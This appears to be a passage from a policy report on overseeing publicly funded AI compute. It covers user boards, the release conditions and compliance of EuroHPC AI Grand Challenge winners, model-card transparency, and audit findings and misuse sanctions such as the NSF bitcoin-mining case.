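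Users who depend on a service also tend to be grateful for it. One Czech researcher told e-INFRA CZ, the national research computing network, that without it they would be "up the creek without a paddle". Its survey had 297 respondents from 50 institutions, but only 96 used the network's supercomputers, while 223 used its grid of ordinary computers. Praise from such a mixed group is weak evidence of how well the supercomputers meet the needs of people who train AI models.

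In Ireland, a user body has openly used a survey to campaign. The users' council of ICHEC, the national supercomputing centre, asked researchers to complete a 15-minute survey while the government was reviewing the country's computing needs. Guerin told them in *Users Council Survey* that their answers would help to "demonstrate the necessity" of a fully operational national centre. The council had written the questions with the centre's management. A survey designed to support the case for a national centre was unlikely to produce evidence against it, though that case may be excellent. The episode also shows that users and operators share an interest in more capacity, which makes a user board poorly suited to overseeing the operator's spending.

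Two recent studies set out to look beyond existing users. One of them, Umar (2026), *Enhancing HPC Adoption Through User-Centred Design*, gathered 67 survey responses in Britain and held workshops on health research and the built environment with about 20 participants each. Umar concludes that people need access they can trust and that fits the way they work, and that access to computing power is not the main problem. The sample is too small to show how widely this is true.

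EuroHPC published a much broader report on end-user requirements on 5 June 2026, covering universities, public administration and industry. It seems to come from a study by BlueOASIS and the Czech centre IT4Innovations. EuroCC Portugal's *Attention to all HPC enthusiasts in Europe* invited developers and providers of supercomputing, as well as users, to take part. Providers and users are likely to disagree about paperwork and waiting times, so an average of all their answers would not be a good guide to what recipients want.

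The most detailed evidence on paperwork comes from Interface's ten interviews in Poland, which lasted about 45 minutes each. Half of the interviewees saw bureaucracy as a possible barrier. One start-up wanted a decision within two to four weeks and access to the machine soon afterwards. EuroHPC's Playground mode easily meets that standard.

In the same interviews, Interface found that three of the ten wanted the operator to keep each user's work separate, securely enough to pass an outside security audit. One start-up said that real external audits would make public centres much more attractive, and preferred specialist audit firms to a government ministry. It had already bought its own machines, partly to save money and partly to protect its data, which it thought made up as much as 95 per cent of the company's value.

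Start-ups seem to object more to one-sided audits than to auditing itself. A funder could offer an exchange in which an independent firm audits the centre's security and the centre gives every user the result. In return, the recipient would let an auditor check how it used its compute hours. Companies worried about their secrets would probably accept the second audit more readily if they had already seen the result of the first.

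### People without a seat

Membership rules exclude people whose applications failed, so they have no vote. NERSC's user group is for people with allocations and the users on their projects, Oak Ridge's is for users on approved projects, and PRACE's old forum was for people who had used its machines.

A user board made up only of recipients has a serious gap, because failed applicants know the most about whether the application form is too long or the eligibility rules are too narrow. Successful applicants have less reason to complain, and may benefit from rules that keep competitors out. If a programme accepts 60 out of 200 applications, such a board represents fewer than a third of applicants. The operator could reserve two seats for recent applicants who received nothing, or at least send all of them a short anonymous survey.

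Potential applicants who never apply are even harder to reach. The Polish start-up that bought its own machines would not appear in any survey of a centre's users. Interviews such as Interface's are the best way to find these companies, but they are expensive, and ten interviews are too few to show how many there are.

People affected by the finished systems have no seats on these bodies either. If the start-up's model helps a hospital decide which patients to see first, those patients have a much greater interest in its safety tests than other users of the machine do. But a patient representative would waste many hours on a typical user committee, because queues and disk quotas don't concern patients. It would make more sense to include affected people in the body that writes the conditions on safety and publication. California's CalCompute consortium, which has seats for labour and consumer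 groups, comes closer to this than any of the user boards.

In EuroHPC, the equivalent would be the discussions that shape its Access Policy. The Access Resource Committee helps prepare calls and already has seats for the public sector and the social sciences. Filling the vacant seats would be an easy start, although an economist or linguist could not represent patients.

### Users as inspectors

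In the communities that Ostrom studied, users often watched one another, and an ordinary user could spot misuse on Oak Ridge's Summit machine. But the charters at NERSC and Oak Ridge give representatives no part in checking other users. NERSC's committee does help evaluate users' submissions to a programme for large-scale science, according to NERSC's *NUG Executive Committee (NUGEX)*. Investigating a colleague for selling computing time is quite different from assessing proposals, which scientists are used to doing.

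Users have a good reason to report some breaches. If a start-up resells 30,000 GPU-hours to an outside customer, the customer's jobs occupy chips that other users are waiting for. Someone in the same queue might also notice that a supposed climate research project is running something else.

Other users have much less reason to report a recipient that breaks its promise to publish. The breach usually happens after the project has stopped using the machine, and it doesn't harm them. They may not even know what the recipient promised. A company that competes with the recipient might want to report it, but a competitor is also who the recipient would least want looking at its logs and files.

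Personal relationships also make users poor inspectors. Researchers in a small field review one another's papers and grant applications, and sit on one another's hiring committees. A representative who accuses a well-known group of misconduct could suffer professionally for years, even if the accusation is correct. Volunteers who can barely attend a one-hour monthly meeting are unlikely to have time for an investigation that requires interviews and legal advice.

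Users could still help without investigating anyone. They could report suspicions through a confidential channel like the one in the 2023 American plan. They could also sit on appeal panels, provided that anyone with a personal or commercial connection to the case steps aside.

User boards are better suited to checking whether the operator enforces the rules fairly. Suppose an operator tells its board that 400 projects have ended, 60 final reports are overdue, and it has blocked new applications from 12 of the 60 groups responsible. Without knowing any names, the board can ask why the other 48 can still apply. If most of them are large groups whose results the operator advertises, the board has found the kind of favouritism an operator is least likely to report about itself.

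## What recipients have released

To check whether an operator enforces its rules, a user board needs a list of what each recipient promised and delivered. Outsiders can compile much of that list for the Large AI Grand Challenge, a European competition that gave five small companies computing time to train language models. Its organisers announced what the companies owed in return.

### The Large AI Grand Challenge

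AI-BOOST, an EU-funded project that runs AI competitions, opened the contest in November 2023 with the European Commission and EuroHPC. *The Large AI Grand Challenge is ongoing*, the Commission's call, offered each of up to four winners €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI in Finland or Leonardo in Italy. Those hours are 20 times what the hypothetical start-up wants. They would cost about $5.5 million at the October 2026 price for an H100, though both machines use older chips, which should rent for less. Only small and medium-sized companies in the EU could enter. Each winner had 12 months to train a language model with at least 30 billion parameters (weights) from scratch.

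The organisers chose four of the 94 applicants: Lingua Custodia in France, Textgain in Belgium, Tilde in Latvia and Unbabel in Portugal. They later added the fifth-ranked company, Multiverse Computing in Spain, and gave it 800,000 hours on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona.

CORDIS, the EU's research results service, reports in *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* that the five winning teams "will have to" release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use, or publish their research findings. In *AI Grand Challenge winners*, LUMI uses the softer wording "expected to".

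Most importantly, the word "or" means that a company with a valuable model can keep it and write a paper instead. The first option is also contradictory, because an open-source licence cannot forbid commercial use. Neither announcement gives winners a deadline for publishing.

Tilde published both model weights and a paper, though either would have met the condition. In September 2025 it released the weights of TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use the model, even commercially, as long as they credit Tilde. Tilde's researchers then described the work in *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026).

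The training run took about 1.5 million of Tilde's 2 million hours. Holding back the last 400,000 would therefore have given the funder little leverage, unless Tilde needed those hours for other experiments. According to its own timeline, Tilde won in June 2024 but got access to LUMI only in September. Funders should count any deadline from the day the recipient can use the machine.

Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM, has released a model about an eighth of the minimum size the contest required. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* gives its size as 3.6 billion parameters and describes larger versions as forthcoming. The company calls the model an alpha version. Its design may well be a better use of the computing hours than a mediocre model of the required size, and the organisers may have agreed to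 the change. But the Commission's announcement celebrates the result without mentioning the minimum, so readers would not know that the model fell short of it.

Unbabel is harder to assess because it had several public allocations and already published open models. Slator's *TransPerfect buys Unbabel* reports that the company released two families of open-weight models, Tower+ and EuroVLM, in June 2025. EuroLLM-22B, from a wider research group that included Unbabel, followed in 2026. According to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), its developers trained the model from scratch and released the weights and training data. It covers all 24 official EU languages, as Unbabel's prize project was meant to, but has only 22 billion parameters. It is unclear whether any of these models used the prize hours. A slide by Unbabel's Martins (2025), in *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*, shows collaborations on at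 least four French, Spanish and Italian supercomputers.

Textgain decided against an open release of CaLICO, a model meant to detect hate speech in every official EU language. The model has to learn from a great deal of hate speech, and Textgain's chief executive, Guy De Pauw, told The Brussels Times, in *The Belgian company building the world's first AI model to track*, that bad actors would use an open version to produce hate speech at scale. Techzine's *Belgian Textgain develops LLM to detect hate speech* gave the summer of 2025 as the expected completion date. There is no sign of a public release, but this isn't a breach because Textgain can publish its findings instead.

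Multiverse planned to train a model from scratch using methods borrowed from quantum computing. It is unclear whether the company has released that model. It is well known for compressing other developers' models, which is not the product it promised.

One of the five companies has clearly released an open model of the required size. The others have released something smaller, something that may come from other allocations, or nothing that an outsider can easily identify. None is clearly in breach, mainly because the condition is easy to meet.

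### Second allocations

EuroHPC awarded the winners more computing time before it could see what they would release, although the prospect of another allocation gives recipients a reason to comply. Tilde announced another 140,000 hours on LUMI in May 2025 and 1.2 million on JUPITER, a new German machine, in June, three months before it published the weights. Unbabel received 32,000 node-hours on MareNostrum 5, starting in May 2025, for a later model, Tower-v3. EuroHPC JU's *Hallucination and Bias mitigation tool for LLM AI models* lists 100,000 node-hours on Leonardo for Multiverse from August 2025.

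There were good reasons for some of these awards. Tilde needed the extra time to adapt its model for practical use, and making it wait could have wasted a year. But EuroHPC could have awarded the hours on condition that the company first met its duties under the contest. This would have been almost no burden to Tilde, and it would have given EuroHPC some leverage over a winner less willing to comply.

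AI-BOOST's public report does not show who complied. CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence for better opportunities and scientific progress* gives the contest's numbers of registrants, applications, prizes and hours, but covers only the period to August 2024, before Tilde could use LUMI. The organisers could show who complied by publishing a one-page list of the five winners with a link to each model or paper.

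Two of the five companies have also been sold or agreed to a sale. TransPerfect (2025), a New York translation company, announced in August 2025 that it had bought Unbabel, three months into the Tower-v3 allocation. OVHcloud (2026), a French cloud company, agreed to buy Dragon LLM the following March. The sale of a recipient is therefore an ordinary event that user agreements should cover. Dragon's model has remained public so far, now apparently under an account in OVHcloud's name, but whoever controls the account could take it down. If the operator held a copy, the model could still be made available.

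### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The second contest opened in February 2026 with a better release condition. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) lists "open weights and architecture" among the requirements, and a paper is no longer an alternative. The contest also requires compliance with the AI Act and a model of at least 400 billion parameters. The winner gets up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year.

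In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, with two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Its announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), promises an "openly available" model but gives neither a licence nor a release date. A Chinese-language news report, 葉 (2026), *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, says the model will have about 500 billion parameters and be released in 2027 under an open-source licence.

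Domyn has some record of openness. In 2024, under its former name, iGenius, it announced Italia, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on Leonardo, as fully open source (iGenius, *Introducing Italia*, 2024). This is only modest reassurance, because a company gives up less by opening a small model than by opening one that rivals the best commercial systems.

EUROPA could cross the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It would then come under the Act's stricter safety rules, and open release would not exempt it from the documentation duties. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* lists 30,324 graphics processors in operation and another 27,104 on the way. If all chips counted equally, running 2.5 per cent of them for a year would supply 6.6 million GPU-hours from the existing chips alone, or 12.6 million from both groups. Reaching the threshold would take about 6.9 million hours on an H100, and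 longer on the many chips that are slower.

The model is not due until 2027, so the operators probably still control compute hours that the consortium needs. They could agree a licence, a deadline and a list of documents now, and require the consortium to deposit the weights before the last stage of training.

### Models from other public machines

BLOOM is the oldest of the large examples. BigScience, an international collaboration of volunteers and research groups, trained it on France's Jean Zay supercomputer in 2022, using 384 GPUs for almost four months, or roughly a million GPU-hours. BigScience released the weights, the training code and a detailed account of the 1.6-terabyte text collection behind the model, and made parts of that collection available to researchers. Many newer models outperform BLOOM, but few are better documented. The licence forbids certain uses, such as giving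 medical advice.

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters trained on the Alps supercomputer. They published the weights, intermediate versions, code and the scripts needed to rebuild the training data. They also excluded websites whose owners had objected to AI crawlers, even if the objection came after the text was collected. The centre runs Alps and helped build the model, so the release is hardly a test of whether an operator can get a reluctant recipient to be open.

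Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, India, won access to 4,096 H100 chips under the IndiaAI Mission in 2025. In early 2026 it released the weights of two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but it has described its training data only in general terms. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, published the weights of the much smaller Param-1 in 2025 under a non-commercial licence, with a paper on how it was made. The mission had not yet chosen BharatGen to build a national model, so the mission's terms cannot explain that release.

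| Recipient or model | Required | Weights | Training data or its description | Code | Model documentation | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | Release for non-commercial use, or publish findings | 30 billion parameters, 2025 | Sources, filters and amounts, 2026 | Training code | Card and paper | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Dragon LLM | Same | 3.6 billion, alpha version | General description on the card | Architecture | Card | Unclear |
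| Unbabel | Same | Several open models, link to the prize unclear | Released for EuroLLM-22B | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Textgain | Same | None known; company opposes open release | None known | None known | None known | None |
| Multiverse | Same | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EUROPA | Open weights and architecture | Due in 2027 | No stated duty beyond the AI Act | Not specified | As the AI Act requires | Open source planned |
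| BLOOM | Publishable research | 176 billion, 2022 | Full description, parts available | Training code | Card and papers | Responsible AI License |
| Apertus | Openness was the project's aim | 8 and 70 billion, 2025 | Description and scripts to rebuild it | Training code | Card and report | Apache 2.0 |
| Sarvam AI | Depends on its agreement | 30 and 105 billion, 2026 | General description | Code to run the models | Cards | Apache 2.0 |
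| BharatGen (Param-1) | Predates its selection by the mission | 2.9 billion, 2025 | Description in a paper | Code to run the model | Card and paper | Non-commercial |

Developers publish weights most readily and training data least readily. The two projects with the fullest data releases, BLOOM and Apertus, were run largely by researchers with no product to sell. A funder that wants training data released therefore has to name it in the agreement, because recipients required to release "the model" will probably release only the weights.

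### Model cards and data descriptions

A model card is a short document that accompanies a model. It should give the model's size and design, how the developer trained it, suitable and unsuitable uses, known weaknesses, and test results in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. A data description should list the sources with their licences and dates, the share of each language, what the developer removed and why, and how it handled personal information.

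TildeOpen shows why both the model card and the paper matter. In December 2025 an outside rating, OSAI Index's *TildeOpen*, found the weights and training code available and the model card adequate, but found no guidance on how Tilde had filtered or sampled its data. Three months later, the paper by Bergmanis and colleagues filled most of that gap. It names the main text collections, gives the amount of text in each language, and describes the filters almost line by line. Outside ratings need checking too, since the index wrongly lists CC-BY-4.0 as approved by the Open Source Initiative.

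One of those filters could affect users. To remove propaganda, the researchers sorted Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the ones whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. The motive was reasonable, but a library or human rights group that uses the model in Russian would want to know that the filter had reduced the material on whole subjects. Such users had no practical way to find out for six months after the release.

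Tilde's model card compares TildeOpen with Google's Gemma 2 on reading comprehension and grammar, where TildeOpen does better. On three tests of knowledge, the card compares TildeOpen only with two other European models. The paper includes Gemma 2 on all five tests, and Gemma 2 wins the three knowledge tests. On one of these, a large multiple-choice test, it scores 69.3 per cent against TildeOpen's 59.9. Tilde may have run the extra comparisons later, but someone choosing a model from the card alone would get too favourable a picture of TildeOpen. The card also has "TODO" in place of some details of how Tilde ran the tests, which a funder's staff could spot in minutes.

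These gaps are small by the industry's standards. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave large AI developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Disclosure was especially poor on training data and computing power. The researchers had added criteria and companies, so the fall partly reflects a harder test. The index also covers everything a company discloses, in cards or elsewhere, and most of these companies do not depend on public compute. Still, the results suggest that a funder cannot rely on ordinary industry practice to produce complete documents.

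The AI Act will require developers of some models to publish a summary of their training content. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word). TildeOpen was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.7 × 10²³ operations. That is above the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, so Tilde should have to publish a summary. Dragon, with 3.6 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold. If the contest's organisers want a data description for a model like that, they have to ask for it themselves.

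### Papers and final reports

Most recipients of public compute produce scientific papers and never train a model for release. Facilities count these papers in two main ways. They ask users to list them in a final report or a new application, or they search published papers for the name of the machine or the number of the project. Users forget to list papers that appear years later, and a search misses any paper that does not acknowledge the machine.

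Few operators seem to publish how often users acknowledge the facility in their papers, though they could estimate this by comparing the papers listed in final reports with those found by searching for the acknowledgement. Suppose final reports list 80 papers, a search finds 60, and 48 appear in both. Then 48 of the 80 reported papers, or 60 per cent, contain the acknowledgement. If the two lists were independent, the true total would be about 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100 papers, 8 of which neither method found. In practice, groups that report their papers also tend to be the ones that include the acknowledgement, so the real share is probably lower than 60 per cent and the real total higher than 100.

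Project numbers are more useful than machine names for tracing a release to its allocation. Bergmanis and colleagues name LUMI and state the hours they used, so it is easy to connect their paper to the prize. Dragon LLM's model card for *Dragon 3B Base alpha* credits EuroHPC and two of its machines, but a company with several allocations on the same machine could use the same wording for any of them. If every model card had to include the project number, anyone could tell which allocation was used for each release.

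EuroHPC's own figures mostly cover what it gives out. Under the heading "Impact", the EuroHPC JU slides list 145 million node-hours awarded and two applications, one of which is training European language models. They don't include the number of papers, models or completed reports. The public pays for these node-hours, but a facility could award all of them without producing anything.

Public project pages have a similar limit. EuroHPC JU's *Tower-v3* lists the machine, hours, dates and aims of Unbabel's later project, all of which EuroHPC knew at the start. The allocation ran until May 2026. If the terms of the 2024 industrial call apply, EuroHPC may publish the final report from May 2027 and could add it to the existing page with very little work.

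### Would they have released anyway?

The record so far cannot show that release conditions cause releases. Unbabel published open models before its prize project was finished, and Domyn had done so before it won the second contest. Tilde, which sells translation and was using TildeOpen in its own service by February 2026, had a business reason to be open. It also asked publishers and libraries to contribute text, which they are more likely to do for a model that everyone can use. These companies might have released the same models without being required to, although perhaps later or under stricter licences, but they could hardly have trained them so soon without the computing time.

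A researcher could get a partial answer from the first contest, which ranked 94 proposals, by comparing how many winners and how many of the companies ranked just below them later published a model. This comparison would still mix the effect of the condition with the much larger effect of 2 million free hours. To separate the two, a funder would have to give similar companies the same hours under different terms.

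Failures are also much harder to find than successes. Tilde, the Commission and LUMI all announced TildeOpen, but nobody issues a press release when a training run goes wrong or a company drops its plans. Multiverse's silence could mean a failed project, a late one, a model kept private for good reasons, or a paper under another title. A short report on unsuccessful projects would be valuable, especially if it kept the next recipient from using a million hours on the same mistake.

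Released models are not always widely used. In 2026 Tilde's model page on Hugging Face showed 2,126 downloads in a month, and Dragon's alpha model had 31. Martins counted more than 400,000 total downloads for Unbabel's open models and those it had helped to build. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems can fetch the same file many times, while a single download can serve a whole ministry. But 31 a month suggests that hardly anyone outside the company is building on Dragon's alpha version. Low use is unsurprising for a demonstration model, and the published design may prove more useful to other developers than the weights.

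### Openness, revenue and misuse

The case for requiring openness is strongest where few companies would otherwise serve the users, as with the small market of Latvian or Estonian speakers. Bergmanis and colleagues found that TildeOpen made up to ten times fewer language errors than leading alternatives. Any school, newspaper or rival company can now build on it. If Tilde had kept the model private, the public would have paid for the computing time and then again to use the model.

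Commercial return is a weaker objection to a duty to release base models than it first appears, at least for companies that sell services. Tilde gave away its base model and sells translation that runs on it. Dragon LLM publishes small models for finance and charges for larger ones, according to *Announcing the LLM Open Finance models*. The larger ones carry the names of Google's, Alibaba's and Meta's models, so they appear to be adaptations of those models rather than the product of the prize. Both companies earn money from adaptation and support that customers need, and they could still sell these after releasing a base model. The objection is much stronger for a company whose base model is its only product. Such a company should probably pay for its compute hours or give the public a share in its success.

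Misuse is a serious reason to keep some models closed, including CaLICO, which has learned to recognise hate speech in 24 languages and could probably also write it. Textgain also has a commercial interest in keeping the model to itself, and a funder cannot easily tell which reason weighs more. The funder can offer an arrangement that addresses only the safety concern. For example, approved researchers could send text to the model on Textgain's servers and get back a rating, without receiving the weights or being able to make the model write anything. Textgain might well agree, since De Pauw said that in a perfect world the research community could have the model. If it refused even this, safety would be a less convincing explanation for keeping the model closed.

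The first contest allowed for such cases by letting every winner publish a paper instead. That excused the one company with a good reason, but also companies with harmless models. A better rule would require every winner to publish a paper, a model card and a data description, and to release the weights by default. A company that wanted an exemption would have to ask before training began, while the funder could still offer the hours to the next applicant.

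## Audit reports and misuse cases

A rule that every winner must release its weights works only if somebody checks compliance. Official auditors are the obvious candidates because they have trained staff and a legal right to see documents, but their reports on EuroHPC and on American science grants mostly cover payments, and recipients of free computing time don't receive any.

### EuroHPC's auditors and evaluators

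The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examines EuroHPC every year. Its *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) approved EuroHPC's accounts and found the body's revenue and payments legal and regular. To test the payments, the auditors randomly sampled five of the year's interim and final grant payments and checked them with the recipients. In one project they found weak control of staff time records. In another, the recipient had calculated daily rates incorrectly and claimed staff costs it was not entitled to.

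None of the Court's observations on EuroHPC concerns what users did with their computing time. This is largely because the Court sampled five payments, and an allocation of free hours, however large, is not a payment.

EuroHPC also reported an error rate of 0.84 per cent for Horizon 2020, the older research programme that accounted for about 80 per cent of its payments in 2024. The rate fell to zero after corrections. It comes from the Commission's audit service and measures the share of spending that broke the funding rules, not whether recipients kept their promises about publication.

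The auditors' priorities are reasonable given the sums involved. The Court drew attention to advances that EuroHPC had paid to a supplier whose financial health was uncertain. EuroHPC could lose up to €88.4 million, more than 300 times the value of the hypothetical start-up's 100,000 GPU-hours.

In 2024 EuroHPC spent only 27 per cent of its budget for Horizon 2020 grant payments, down from 36 per cent the year before. It said it had fallen behind in checking grant holders' technical and financial reports, so it postponed the payments to 2025. If access conditions include a holdback tied to reports, it could run into the same delay, so it would need an automatic release date.

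Staff shortages may be part of the reason. At the end of 2024 EuroHPC had 40 employees and had still not filled 14 of the 39 posts it was granted in 2021. Even so, reading final reports should be manageable. If each of the 2,334 projects that had received computing time by autumn 2025 filed a report that took half a day to check, checking them all would take a little over five person-years, which one or two people could do over several years.

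The audit for 2025 had a similar result. According to Capital's *Cercetarea UE, sub lupa auditorilor*, a Romanian news report, the Court found the accounts of all 12 EU research partnerships reliable and qualified its opinion on payments at only one, the partnership for global health. Grant holders were still using wrong staff rates and claiming ineligible costs. The auditors saw no significant difference between Horizon 2020 and its successor, so the successor's simpler cost-reporting rules, though they save recipients time, do not seem to make claims more accurate.

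An evaluation can assess what a programme achieved as well as what it spent. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) has an annex on EuroHPC, which quotes an outside study that credits the programme with "an immense impact" on European supercomputing. Part of the annex's evidence is that total computing power grew almost sixteenfold between 2017 and 2024, and Europe's share of the world total rose from 12 to 20.8 per cent. However, according to the footnotes, both figures count every EU machine on a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, including machines that EuroHPC did not buy.

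The evidence on use is weaker. According to the evaluation, EuroHPC's machines run "hundreds" of scientific and industrial applications, but the footnote cites a 2020 Nvidia estimate of how many applications ran on the world's most powerful supercomputers. Nvidia sells the chips, and its estimate is not a count of European projects. EuroHPC could have produced a better figure from the final reports that recipients must already write. The Commission is also a weak judge of EuroHPC's success because it helps fund the programme and sits on its Governing Board.

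EuroHPC's yearly activity report is the best place for figures on recipients. The 2024 edition gives the error rate for grants in its chapter on internal control, which should also include the number of overdue final reports and suspended accounts. EuroHPC JU's *Publications* dates the 2025 edition to 30 June 2026.

In the same month, EuroHPC JU posted a Governing Board decision on an anti-fraud strategy for 2026 to 2028. Its value for public compute depends on whether it treats compute hours as something people can steal. A strategy limited to grants would cover inflated salaries and double claims. To detect resale of hours or a false claim to be a small company, EuroHPC's investigators would need usage and ownership records, which grant claims do not contain.

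In *The European Commission's anti-fraud strategy* (2026), the European Court of Auditors found the Commission's own, larger strategy comprehensive but its assessment of fraud risks flawed. The planned actions were often not ambitious enough, and the Commission's reporting did not fully reflect the results. EuroHPC could avoid the reporting problem quite easily by publishing the number of suspected cases each year, how each one was discovered and how it ended.

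### American audits and what follows them

American universities, non-profit organisations, and state and local governments must hire an outside auditor every year if they spend enough federal money. The threshold was $500,000 a year in 2014 and had risen to $750,000 by 2018. The start-up is a company, so the rule would not cover it.

Many of the faults these audits find go uncorrected. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014) describes 220 audit reports covering $8.4 billion of NSF spending. The office investigates fraud and waste independently of NSF's management. The auditors made 157 findings at 93 organisations, on matters such as poor time records and late progress reports. More than a third of the findings repeated ones from earlier audits, and one had recurred for seven years in a row, which suggests that organisations can ignore findings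 with little consequence.

Audits are often defective. The NSF Office of Inspector General checked 41 sets of audit documents and found that only 27 fully met federal reporting rules (*Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2018). Six of the other 14 were late. A funder that relies on outside auditors therefore needs some staff to check their work.

A questioned cost is only an allegation, because the inspector general recommends and NSF decides, so even a clear finding may not cost the recipient anything. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, auditors questioned $6.3 million of spending, and NSF upheld $43,551, or 0.7 per cent. NSF thought the university's treatment of summer salaries complied with its policy and that its records were adequate. The inspector general disagreed, and an outsider can't easily tell who was right.

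That case was not typical. In the six months to March 2014, NSF ruled on $17.3 million of questioned costs and disallowed $11.5 million, about two-thirds. If those decisions are any guide, a 30 per cent chance of catching a breach means only about a 20 per cent chance of a penalty, and the compliance condition should use the lower figure.

### The researcher who mined bitcoin

In the best-documented case of misuse of public computing time, the NSF Office of Inspector General received reports that someone was using NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin, a digital currency that computers generate by doing very large numbers of calculations. The *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) found that a researcher had misused more than $150,000 of computing time to produce bitcoins then worth $8,000 to $10,000.

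The researcher claimed he had been running tests, but neither university had authorised any, and both concluded that the use was improper. They reported that he had connected remotely and might have tried to hide what he was doing, for example by reaching one machine through a mirror site in Europe.

He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer, which was sensible because he had already misused machines at two universities. On the inspector general's recommendation, NSF also suspended him government-wide during the investigation. By September 2014 the inspector general's office had finished investigating and had not found enough evidence of criminal intent. It recommended that NSF debar him from federal awards for three years and recover the cost of the computing time.

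The office also recommended that NSF treat the bitcoins as program income, meaning money earned from federally funded work, and recover them. The government later auctioned the coins, and by March 2018 NSF had received almost $820,000. That was more than five times the cost of the computing time and at least 80 times what the coins had been worth in 2014.

The rise in price was luck, but it shows a weakness in penalties based on the value of the hours. If the only penalty had been to repay $150,000, a 7 per cent chance of being caught would have been enough to make mining unprofitable on average when the coins were worth $10,000. At $820,000, even certain repayment would have left the researcher $670,000 better off. A start-up that secretly uses its hours to train a valuable private model could also gain more than it would have to repay, so the user agreement should give the funder a claim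 to whatever the recipient earns from unauthorised use. Enforcing that claim would be harder than seizing bitcoins, because a company can keep a copy of a model it has handed over.

Mining also produced less than seven cents' worth of bitcoin, at the 2014 valuation, for each dollar of public computing time, so it made sense only for someone who was not paying for the machine. At the October 2026 price, $150,000 buys about 55,000 GPU-hours. A recipient who resold them at half the market price would make $75,000, roughly eight times what the coins were worth when the case came to light. Resale is therefore likely to tempt more recipients than mining does.

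The universities' case was fairly easy to prove because they only had to show that nobody had approved any tests and that the machines had been mining. Misuse would be harder to prove if the start-up had permission to train a medical language model but trained a general one that a customer wanted. It could argue that the general model was a necessary first step, and it might be right. That argument would be easier to test if the application described the planned work precisely.

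The case also took about four years to close, from the inspector general's first description of it to the report that the auction money had reached NSF. A start-up might have been sold or dissolved by then. Closing a user's account is the only sanction that can take effect immediately, which is a good reason to let operators do it without waiting for the funder's investigators.

Outsiders are responsible for some misuse. In May 2020, intruders with stolen login details broke into several European supercomputers, and centres in Britain, Germany and Switzerland took machines offline. Security teams linked some of the attacks to cryptocurrency mining. The attacks mainly hurt ordinary users, who were locked out for days, and the sanctions that worked against the American researcher are nearly useless against an unknown intruder. Operators also need to consider whether an account was stolen before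 they punish anyone. If the start-up's account starts mining at night from another country, its engineers may be the victims, and the fair response is to suspend the account at once and decide later whether anyone at the company was at fault.

### From a closed account to prison

The bitcoin case involved several sanctions, but the inspector general's reports contain a much wider range for cash grants.

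| Sanction | Who received it | Type of support | What it cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of access | Researcher who mined bitcoin | Computing time | Use of all NSF-funded supercomputers |
| Temporary suspension | The same researcher | Computing time | Federal awards during the investigation |
| Recovery of proceeds | The same researcher | Computing time | Bitcoins that sold for almost $820,000 |
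| Final payment revoked | Small business with inadequate time records | Grant | $75,000, and another $120,000 returned in a settlement |
| Settlement | College accused of keeping inadequate spending records | Grant | More than $160,000 and a five-year compliance plan |
| Settlement with exclusion | Researcher accused of falsifying ethics approvals | Grants | More than $130,000 and about 19 months without federal grants |
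| Debarment | Non-profit director who took federal money while already barred | Grant | Five years without federal awards |
| Prison | Employee who embezzled from a research institute | Grants and other funds | 19 months, and repayment of about $798,000 |

Missing documentation can be expensive. The NSF Office of Inspector General reported in 2014 that NSF had also withheld final payments of $74,944 and $67,221 from two companies that had misrepresented how well they tracked staff time. NSF did not need to go to court because it still held the money. These sums are a little larger than the $54,800 worth of hours that a 20 per cent holdback would keep from the start-up, so a public funder has already been willing to withhold more than that from small companies.

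All these penalties concerned financial records, for which accountants have settled standards. An investigator can say with some confidence that a timesheet is missing or false. It is much harder to judge whether a three-paragraph description of a training dataset's sources is adequate, unless the agreement lists what the description must contain.

According to the NSF Office of Inspector General, a researcher submitted false ethics board approvals with four proposals, and NSF funded all four with more than $2.3 million in total. The researcher's university found one of the false approvals in a routine audit and returned the $1.6 million award it belonged to. Investigators then found the other three, including one on which the researcher had placed a new title over the old one. He settled without admitting liability. Compute programmes that ask applicants for proof of ethics approval could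 prevent this fraud by confirming each approval directly with the ethics board, which would take one email per project.

The settlement also covered false certifications in the researcher's annual reports. This is a good argument for requiring recipients of computing time to sign a few specific statements in their final reports, such as "we did not sell any hours" and "we released the model on this date". Recipients would find it much harder to blame confusion for a signed false statement than for a broken promise.

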